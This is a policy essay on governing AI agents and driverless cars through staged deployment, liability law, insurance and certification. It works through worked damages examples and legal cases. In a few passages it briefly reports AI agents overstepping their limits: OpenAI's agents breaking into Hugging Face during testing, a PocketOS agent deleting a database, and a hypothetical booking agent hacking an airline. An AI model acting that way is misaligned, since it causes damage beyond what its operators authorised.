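Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value." *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to companies deciding when to adopt AI. A company that waits keeps its choices open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its offices. A pilot, or limited trial, costs more than waiting and is worth the money only if it improves the later decision. The model covers only the company's own profits and leaves out harm to anyone else.

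*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also considers harm to society. It distinguishes learning by waiting, which comes with time, from learning by doing, which comes with wider use of a technology. Waiting delays the benefits, but wider use risks spreading a harmful technology irreversibly. In the paper's model, a company decides in each period how far to expand a technology and can never scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator, but it also takes more risk than society would like, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does.

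Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that the regulator should cap how far the company may expand in each period and change the cap as new information arrives. The cap should follow the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and society also benefits from its restraint. They prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk within the limits of the model.

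Koh and Sanguanmoo's mathematical argument supports staged deployment, but they leave open how high the cap should be, who should set it, and how to enforce it. Their assumption that expansion is permanent fits bombs, an example from their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), because people will always know how to build them once they have learned. It fits a hospital's agent less well, because the hospital can still remove the agent, at least while it has a storeroom.

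Koh and Sanguanmoo also think that the 2023 call for a pause in AI development looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in did little harm, so their point largely stands. But the good outcome so far doesn't show that it was wise to take the risk of continuing.

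### The costs of acting too early

Delay often hurts people who are hard to identify. Suppose a country has 2,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars could do a tenth of all driving with half as many deaths per mile. They would save about 100 lives a year. If regulators spent three years making sure the cars were safe, about 300 people would die who might have lived. The delay might still be right if it prevented a fault in the whole fleet, but regulators should count both the people who would die because of the delay and those it would protect.

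An early rule may also fit the wrong technology. A cautious legislator regulating cars in 1908 might have written rules about frightened horses and missed leaded petrol. Similarly, a 2023 law requiring chatbots to filter out dangerous text wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted a database. It is also hard to write a good test for something nobody has seen. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, targeted models "not yet known to exist", according to a legislative analysis quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which makes a legal case for precaution.

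Established companies can benefit from caution too. Sunstein says European farmers have invoked precaution to hold back American competitors, who are more likely to grow genetically modified crops. A burden of proof that applies only to new products has a similar effect. The hospital's old ordering system would be exempt from the test that a new agent has to pass, even though it might have failed.

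Collingridge's advice applies to rules as well as machines. A legislature can give a rule an expiry date, or let a regulator adjust a technical threshold without a new law. Either step reduces the harm from a mistaken rule but doesn't eliminate it, because companies build their businesses around rules and then lobby to keep them. Kapoor and Narayanan would also want a stronger justification for a precautionary rule than for a penalty imposed after harm occurs.

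### Regulation or liability

The main alternative to rules that apply beforehand is liability, which can also prevent accidents because the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four conditions that determine which works better, and they lead to different conclusions for driverless cars and AI agents.

| Condition | Regulation has the advantage if | Driverless cars | AI agents |
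|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | The regulator knows more than the companies | Companies know their software, but regulators can test driving | Companies know more, but each knows only part |
| Who can pay | Companies couldn't pay for all the harm | Usually yes for one crash, perhaps not for a fault in a whole fleet | Often doubtful, especially for small companies |
| Whether victims will sue | Those responsible might escape a lawsuit | Likely, since a crash is visible and the car is identifiable | Less likely, since victims may not notice or know whom to sue |
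| Administrative cost | Checking everyone costs little compared with lawsuits | Moderate: few companies and one task | Very high for all agents, lower for a few dangerous uses |

The first condition is the least clear for agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model for a particular job are often smaller and less skilled. The final user understands the job but may never hear about the weaknesses, and some risks appear only when the parts work together. Liability makes a company careful about risks it can foresee, so it is less effective when each party knows only part of what it needs to foresee them. A regulator could help by requiring each company to share what it knows.

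Two considerations favour regulating agents before they cause harm over relying on lawsuits afterwards. A company that can't pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one, and the victims of an attack like the one on RubyGems may take months to learn whose agents were responsible, which makes a lawsuit less likely.

Shavell suggested that societies have broadly chosen sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Governments seem to do almost the reverse with autonomous systems. Liability should work fairly well for most driverless-car crashes, yet governments usually require approval before the cars are deployed. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test for the vehicles. Companies usually need no permission to deploy an AI agent, although liability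 is likely to work less well for agents than for driverless cars.

Knowledge and administrative cost partly explain why regulators license drivers but not autonomous agents. Regulators have watched people drive for a century and know what a bad driver looks like, but nobody has a test for an agent that might be asked to do anything. The lack of a test is a good reason not to license every agent, but it doesn't apply to an agent with one dangerous job. For example, a regulator knows what a lethal dose of chlorine is and can check whether an agent can order one.

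## Can liability make companies careful before anyone is hurt?

Courts award damages after an accident, but a company can take them into account years earlier. Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost its victims $100 million. If the company expects to pay, the risk costs it an average of $2 million a year. A $500,000 safety check that halves the chance would save the company $1 million, so it is worth buying. But if only a quarter of victims would sue and win, the check would save just $250,000, and the company would probably skip it.

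By Shavell's conditions, liability also works badly when a company doesn't understand the risk or couldn't pay for the harm. Knight Capital already had the incentive that liability creates, because it stood to lose its own money, but it still traded without a limit that could block its orders.

### One accident under three rules

A man uses a pharmacy chain's app to renew his mother's heart medicine and asks for two months' supply. The chain runs an AI agent that it bought from a developer. The agent confuses quantity with strength and sends one month's tablets at double the dose. His mother takes them as the label directs and ends up in intensive care.

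If a human pharmacist had carelessly made this mistake, the mother could have sued the chain, even if its managers had done nothing wrong. An AI agent isn't a person, so no court can find it careless. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that an influential summary of American agency law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and concludes that a company is responsible for what its tool does. That conclusion works well for promises. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a customer. But the conclusion is too simple for injuries, because the owner of a tool usually has to pay only if someone was careless or the tool was defective.

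Under negligence, the mother must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure hurt her. She would have little case against her son, who made an ordinary request. Her strongest claim is against the chain, which could have had a pharmacist check any change of dose. To win against the developer, she would need evidence that it knew or should have known about the confusion, and most of that evidence is in the developer's test records.

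The developer couldn't defend itself just by showing that its rivals don't test for dosing errors either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one, but the court still found a lack of care because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

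Under strict liability, the mother would not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can put other people at great risk even when everyone is careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and compares them with developing the most advanced AI (Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*). The comparison fits training such models, which few companies do, better than using them, since an agent that renews prescriptions may soon be as common as a pharmacist.

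Under product liability, the mother must prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury. This is also strict liability in theory, but many American courts ask whether a safer design was feasible, which brings back much of the argument about reasonable care. She must also persuade the court that software is a product. That is getting easier, since in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

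| Rule | What the mother must prove | Developer | Pharmacy chain | Son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care that caused her injury | Possible, with its test records | Her strongest claim | Very weak |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity is abnormally dangerous and caused her injury | Only if a court or legislature extends the rule to AI | The same, and less likely | None |
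| Product liability | A defect that caused her injury | Her strongest claim | Possible, if the chain counts as a seller | None |

Liability rules also affect whether a company deploys an agent. Suppose the developer takes every reasonable precaution, but the agent still causes $30,000 of injuries a year per pharmacy, and the developer earns $20,000 a year from each one. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing because it was careful, so it signs up as many pharmacies as it can. Under strict liability, it loses $10,000 a year on each pharmacy until it improves the agent or raises the price. Hasty deployment often means releasing a carefully developed agent too widely or too soon, and strict liability discourages this better than negligence does.

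### Proving the cause

Suppose the agent makes ten serious dosing errors in every million renewals, and a simple limit on dose changes would have prevented four of them. Each of the ten victims can show only a 40% chance that the missing limit caused her injury. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so the company may pay nobody, even though its carelessness hurt four people. If the limit would have prevented seven errors, the company may have to pay all ten victims.

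Good records can solve this problem. If the log shows that the agent doubled the dose in a single step, an expert can say whether the limit would have blocked it. Rerunning the request is less useful, because the agent may answer differently the second time. The companies hold the logs, so the victim needs a court order to see them. Companies that fear such orders may be less willing to write honest incident reports.

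Strict liability makes causation easier to prove, but it still has to be proved. The mother would no longer have to show what a careful company would have done, but she would still have to show that the double dose, not her heart condition, put her in hospital. That may be simple for one patient, but it would be much harder for a town where an agent had slightly overdosed the water for a year.

### A crash in Florida

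In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame between a machine's maker and the person who should have been watching it. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked car, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

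In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault for the death of a bystander in a crash involving a Model S that was driving itself. According to the Chinese technology site 快科技, Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026).

Tesla appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Angulo and the Benavides estate reply that Tesla misled the driver about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If the verdict stands, a company that sells AI agents and relies on a human approver as the safeguard could share the blame when the approver stops paying attention, especially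 if its advertising encouraged the inattention.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million based on the $43 million figure. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive over what he calls a "reckless, unacceptably risky product", so he seems to support liability for some companies more than for others. A bill in Florida's senate to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

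The appeal was still pending in November 2026, more than seven years after the crash. In that time, an AI developer may replace its model a dozen times. The threat of damages can still influence the developer when it deploys an agent, but the verdict comes far too late for the developer to learn from it what it did wrong.

### Can liability make companies too careful?

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the appeals court that the Tesla verdict could stifle innovation (Kang (2026), in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). A Green member of the European Parliament also rejected the innovation objection to liability: "If a phone charger explodes in your house,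 we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Both sides have a stake in the answer, but the Chamber's complaint is based on a real problem. A company pays for the harm it does but usually earns much less than the full value of the harm it prevents. Suppose driverless cars kill 100 people a year on roads where human drivers would have killed 200. If the makers pay $10 million for each death, they owe $1 billion a year. The human drivers might have paid only $100,000 for each death, or $20 million in total, because most of them have little insurance and few assets. The makers of the safer cars would then pay 50 times as much. This could keep driverless cars off the road, though it is as good a reason to make human drivers carry more insurance as to protect manufacturers.

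Punitive damages can also be too high or too low. Economists often justify them as making up for the cases in which a company escapes liability. By that reasoning, a total of $243 million for $43 million of harm is right if Tesla pays for only about 18% of the harm it is responsible for. If it nearly always pays, the award is far too high. An estimate of that percentage would be more useful to a court than general claims about innovation, although the law also uses punitive damages to punish.

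Someone can pay for the damage from an exploding charger or a car crash. A catastrophe could cause more damage than anyone can pay for, so the greater danger there is that liability leaves companies too careless.

### Harm larger than the company

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs an agent with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The firm could halve that chance by spending $500 million on precautions. This would reduce expected harm from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the precautions would save society twice what they cost.

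The firm sees it differently because it can't lose more than the $10 billion it has. A 1% chance of losing that much costs it $100 million on average. Halving the chance would save it only $50 million, and the precautions cost $500 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay $200 billion but can't collect the full amount. The precautions would pay for themselves only if the firm were worth at least $100 billion. Even a company that large might limit its liability by running the agent through a small subsidiary.

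A victim suing for negligence could also lose because they can't prove causation. The precautions would only have halved the risk, so there is an even chance that the disaster would have happened anyway, and the victim has to show a more than 50% chance that the lack of precautions caused it.

#### Punitive damages for small accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes making companies pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases where they can still pay.

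Suppose the fault that could cause the $200 billion disaster also has a 50% chance of causing a $20 million accident first. The firm could pay only $10 billion of the disaster's cost, leaving $190 billion unpaid. Since the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the expected unpaid cost is $1.9 billion. To make the firm bear that cost, a court would have to add $3.8 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened, because there is only a 50% chance that it will. Halving both risks would then save the firm about $1 billion on average, so spending $500 million on precautions would be well worth it.

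This solution is elegant, but a court would need to know that the chance of disaster was 1%, and experts disagree about such figures by far more than a factor of two. An award of $3.8 billion for $20 million of damage is also 190 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Weil accepts that current law falls short because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages (*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*).

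Companies could also respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the risk of disaster. Suppose a $50 million filter did this. It would save the firm about $1.9 billion, and the precautions that reduce the risk of disaster would again be worth only $50 million to it. The public would still face that risk, but without the small accidents to warn of it. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this danger. He wants the size of the award to depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm also reduces the large risk. A company would then pay little extra for an accident it could have prevented without reducing the large risk. That is the right principle, but it gives the court another quantity to estimate.

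Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung therefore think liability should have a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because liability directly addresses what he considers the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. His argument is strongest for harm that companies can pay for. For harm too large for them to pay for, his proposal needs new legislation, just as regulation does.

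#### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require the firm to buy insurance before it deploys the agent. To cover the whole $200 billion, an insurer would have to charge at least $2 billion if the risk were 1%, and at least $1 billion once the firm had taken its precautions. The firm would save twice as much on its premium as it spent on the precautions. This would give it a reason to take them before any accident happened, and a firm unable to afford the premium would not be allowed to deploy its agent.

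This works only if the required cover is very large. With $20 billion of cover, the firm would save only $150 million by taking the precautions, counting the $10 billion of its own money still at risk. It would need about $90 billion of cover for the precautions to save it $500 million. Weil's proposals now include an insurance requirement that rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

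Insurers would also need to distinguish careful firms from careless ones. If they charge both the same premium, a firm gains nothing by being careful, and insurance makes the problem worse.

Some insurers have been withdrawing from AI instead. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re began insuring the performance of AI systems in 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI errors. These policies cover ordinary business losses, which are far smaller than $90 billion.

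Insurers have good reason to be cautious about covering autonomous agents. They can predict a year's car accidents fairly well because crashes are mostly independent, but customers who run the same faulty agent could all claim on the same day.

#### A pool like the one for nuclear power

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover the worst possible accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and has amended it several times since. As of 2024, each plant had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which caps the total at roughly $16 billion. After a serious release of radiation, victims don't have to prove negligence. In return, the operators owe nothing above the cap, and Congress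 decides whether to pay the rest.

The pool is largely untested. Insurers paid about $71 million over the Three Mile Island accident, and no accident has been expensive enough to require money from the other operators. Critics call the cap a subsidy, since the public bears any loss above it. Kierans and colleagues note that a cap on liability does not limit the actual harm, and the Fukushima accident in Japan cost many times $16 billion.

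A pool for AI could pay victims more but make each firm less careful. Suppose 30 firms each promise to pay up to $5 billion after a disaster, and owe nothing beyond that. Victims could receive $150 billion. But the firm with the dangerous agent would have only $5 billion at risk, so halving a 1% chance of disaster saves it an expected $25 million, half as much as without the pool.

The other members would still want the firm to take the precautions, because together the 30 firms would save $750 million, more than the $500 million cost. A pool that can inspect its members and expel careless ones might therefore succeed where liability alone fails. It would work less well with few members. If only five companies build the most advanced models, the pool holds $25 billion and its members save $125 million, too little to justify the precautions. Their models might also share a fault, in which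 case all five companies would need the pool at the same time.

### Europe's new rules and the missing directive

The mother with the wrong tablets would have a better case in the European Union than before, provided the agent went on the market after December 9, 2026, when the EU's new Product Liability Directive starts to apply. The directive covers software however a company supplies it, including over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

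The injured person would have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A court could order the developer to disclose evidence and, if it refused, presume that the agent was defective. The developer couldn't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the fault. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also counts as its manufacturer, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). This could affect the many firms that adapt someone else's model for a particular job.

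A directive takes effect through national laws, and governments have moved at different speeds. In October 2026, Germany had taken significant steps but Spain was still at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, so the old and new rules will both apply for about ten years.

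The new directive is designed for injured people, so it leaves out many of the accidents that AI agents have caused. Only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped the company PocketOS when an agent deleted its database. It covers damaged private data but not money that an agent loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. Hugging Face couldn't have used the directive either, both because it is a company and because the agents that attacked it were in a test.

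In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to address some of these gaps. It would have made it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI, partly by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, but after the incidents of 2026, some members of the European Parliament want to try again. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews one of them, Brando Benifei, about the gaps the withdrawal left, and notes that the debate now includes harm during testing. By late October, the centrist parties that support the Commission's president were divided over whether to bring liability rules back.

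Italy has acted alone, and since September 30, 2026, people harmed by an AI system there can ask for evidence, rely on a presumption of causation that the defendant may rebut, and sue the defendant's insurer directly (Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*). In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but it doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

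### American law when nobody meant to hack

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. California has one, AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the mother sued in California, neither the developer nor the pharmacy chain could say that the agent did it on its own. But AB 316 doesn't make anyone strictly liable, so both could still argue that they had been careful, that they couldn't have foreseen the error, or that someone else was at fault.

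It is harder to say whether a company is liable when its agents hack someone. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI intended them to. Dickinson Wright points out that legislators wrote hacking laws for humans who meant to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar point at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

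#### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had considered a related question a few weeks earlier. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant wasn't allowed on its website, then sued in November 2025. A district court blocked the assistant from the site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on August 4.

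The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with the help of a tool and that Perplexity wasn't accessing them, because only the browser on the user's device communicates with Amazon. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that a broader reading could have exposed ordinary users to criminal charges, which the court wanted to avoid.

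The decision is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under tort law, which covers negligence and product liability (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the appeals court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). A judge has since dismissed parts of Amazon's amended complaint but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

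The ruling makes sense for an assistant that does what its user asks, but it is less helpful when an agent does something nobody asked for. Suppose a user tells an agent to find a cheap flight, and the agent breaks into an airline's database. The user didn't intend the break-in, and the agent is a tool that can't commit a crime. If the developer didn't intend it either, perhaps nobody has broken the hacking law, although the airline could still sue for negligence. The Hugging Face case differs in that OpenAI was running its own agents for itself and had no customer to blame.

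#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill to close this gap. Someone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable under the hacking law. A developer would be liable if it failed to build reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack (MeriTalk). The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an offence.

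This would make it much easier to bring a case over an incident like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, given the warnings it had received since May. The bill also includes criminal liability, and Murphy says it could send executives to prison. The threat of prison might deter even the head of a judgment-proof firm, who has little reason to fear damages the firm can't pay.

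But the bill deals only with hacking, so it wouldn't cover the double dose or a poisoned water supply. It also doesn't go as far as the strict liability that Ohm recommended. It still wasn't law in November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI.

Plaintiffs are already trying to use existing law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, arguing that a company can't avoid responsibility by claiming "an AI did it." OpenAI is contesting the suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards.

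### Contracts that move the bill

Developers are also using contracts to decide who pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. That might be fair if the customer controlled the risk. The pharmacy chain can add a pharmacist's check, but it can't see how the model handles quantities and strengths, so the term puts part of the risk on the party that knows less about it.

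The mother never signed the contract, so it doesn't stop her from suing the developer, and the EU directive doesn't let a company use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. The term gives the developer a claim against the pharmacy chain afterwards, but it can recover only what the chain is able to pay. If the mother and other patients win $50 million from the developer, and the chain is worth $5 million, the developer can recover at most $5 million and must pay the other $45 million itself, so it still has a strong reason to fix the agent. But if the patients sue only the chain, because carelessness there is easier to prove, they will share $5 million and the developer may pay nothing.

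## Can certification keep unsafe systems out of use?

If a pharmacy's AI agent doubles a dose, a lawsuit can begin only after someone has taken the tablets. Certification is meant to prevent that harm. Where the law makes a certificate a condition of use, the pharmacy can't legally use an agent without one. But many certificates cover less than people assume, and some laws that call for audits let a company release its system whatever the auditor finds.

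### What a certificate covers

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that controls the chlorine in water plants. An inspector could certify the product by checking that this version of the agent, connected to these valves, can't deliver a dangerous dose. She could certify the process by checking that the company tests every new version and investigates every fault. Or she could certify the organisation by checking that it has qualified staff, enough money and managers who act on warnings.

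A product certificate is the most direct evidence of safety, but it goes out of date when the company changes the product. CrowdStrike's Falcon had been through Microsoft's certification tests, but a later file crashed it. A certificate for a process or an organisation lasts longer but gives a buyer less information about any particular system. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) makes this criticism of international management standards, under which a company can follow every procedure and still deploy an unsafe system.

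Who does the checking also matters. Self-assessment is cheap and draws on the maker's own knowledge, but Knight Capital assessed its own controls and concluded that they met the SEC's rule. An outside auditor may be stricter if reporting bad news doesn't threaten its income. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, arranged for them to be paid from a common fund, and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less.

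An AI agent's behaviour is harder to measure than smoke, so someone auditing agents could more easily be lenient without anyone noticing. The auditor might also have only five or six possible customers, and could hardly afford to lose one.

### A permit for a driverless car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines all three kinds of certification. The government aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, but the Act already sets out the main steps for, for example, a company that wants to run driverless taxis in Leeds.

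1. The car goes through type approval, the technical approval that any new model of car needs.
2. The company applies for authorisation as the body responsible for how the car drives. It has to be of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the job.
3. The company shows that the car can drive itself "safely and legally" with nobody watching the road. Ministers have to write the safety principles for this test, and must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
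4. The authorisation states where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself.
5. Because nobody in the taxi is responsible for driving, a licensed operator has to oversee its journeys.
6. Once the taxis are running, the regulator monitors them. It can demand information, order changes, impose fines, and vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Giving it false safety information is a crime.

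The Act leaves much of the third step to regulations. The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that the company submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company in Leeds might claim that its taxi is at least as safe as a careful driver on city streets up to 30 miles an hour, except in snow. It would support this with narrower claims, such as that the taxi stops for people who step into the road at night, and back each one with track tests, simulations and miles driven with a safety driver on board. It would also have to state its assumptions, such as that staff will answer a taxi's request for help within ten seconds.

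In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. Waymo said that so many requests arrived at once that replies were slow and stationary taxis added to the congestion. A safety case would put in writing the assumption that staff can reply quickly enough, so that a regulator could challenge it by asking what happens if 200 taxis need help at once.

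A safety case, the written argument that a system is safe, only helps if somebody challenges it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance plane, caught fire in flight and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The plane had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards marked "open". The company that wants the permit also writes the safety case, so the regulator needs staff with the time and skill to challenge it.

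Regulators can suspend a permit after a crash, as California did with the driverless car company Cruise in 2023. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not at first seen footage of the dragging. Because the cars needed permits, the department could stop them before anyone had proved negligence in court, but it still depended on Cruise for much of what it knew about the crash.

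### How many miles are enough?

After n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the death rate is below about 3/n per mile, provided every mile carries the same small risk. The same rule works for doses, transcripts or anything else we can count. A clean record over Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would rule out, with the same confidence, a risk above about 1 in 160 million per transcript.

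Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). For each kind of event, they calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without one to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than American drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
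|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

A single death during the trial would raise the first requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo has the best data for comparison. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025 (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). They compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or were suspected of causing a serious injury. The largest improvement was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions,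 where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (margin of error 87% to 99%).

Waymo's employees wrote the study, but outsiders can check much of it because the crash data come from reports that federal rules require Waymo to file. The study is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. It can't establish much about deaths, because human drivers at RAND's rate would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, 56.7 million miles would only rule out a rate above 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate. Waymo's website put the total at 127 million miles by September 2025, less than half of what RAND's calculation requires.

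There is also some doubt about which crashes to count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. A count of every fatal crash involving a Waymo would include this one, though it is no evidence of how well the software drives.

No company could afford to collect this much evidence by driving 275 million miles on a test track before release, and a track has no drunk drivers or fallen power lines unless the testers think of adding them. Staged deployment collects the evidence on real roads while few people are at risk. Suppose a new driverless car is ten times as deadly as a human driver, but nobody knows it yet. Over its first 4 million miles it would kill 0.4 people on average, and unusually frequent injuries would probably expose the problem. If the company went straight to 275 million miles, the car would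 kill about 30 people.

This calculation assumes that injuries are a reasonable guide to deaths. They usually are, because a car that brakes late will cause both, but a rare fault might cause no minor crashes before it kills a busload of people. The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same. After a software update, the old miles count only to the extent that the new version drives like the old one, and somebody has to judge how similar the two are.

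### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is the usual model for certifying dangerous machines, with good reason. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. Pilot training and accident investigation explain part of this record, but regulators also examine airliners far more closely than anyone examines AI agents. Regulators still approved the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

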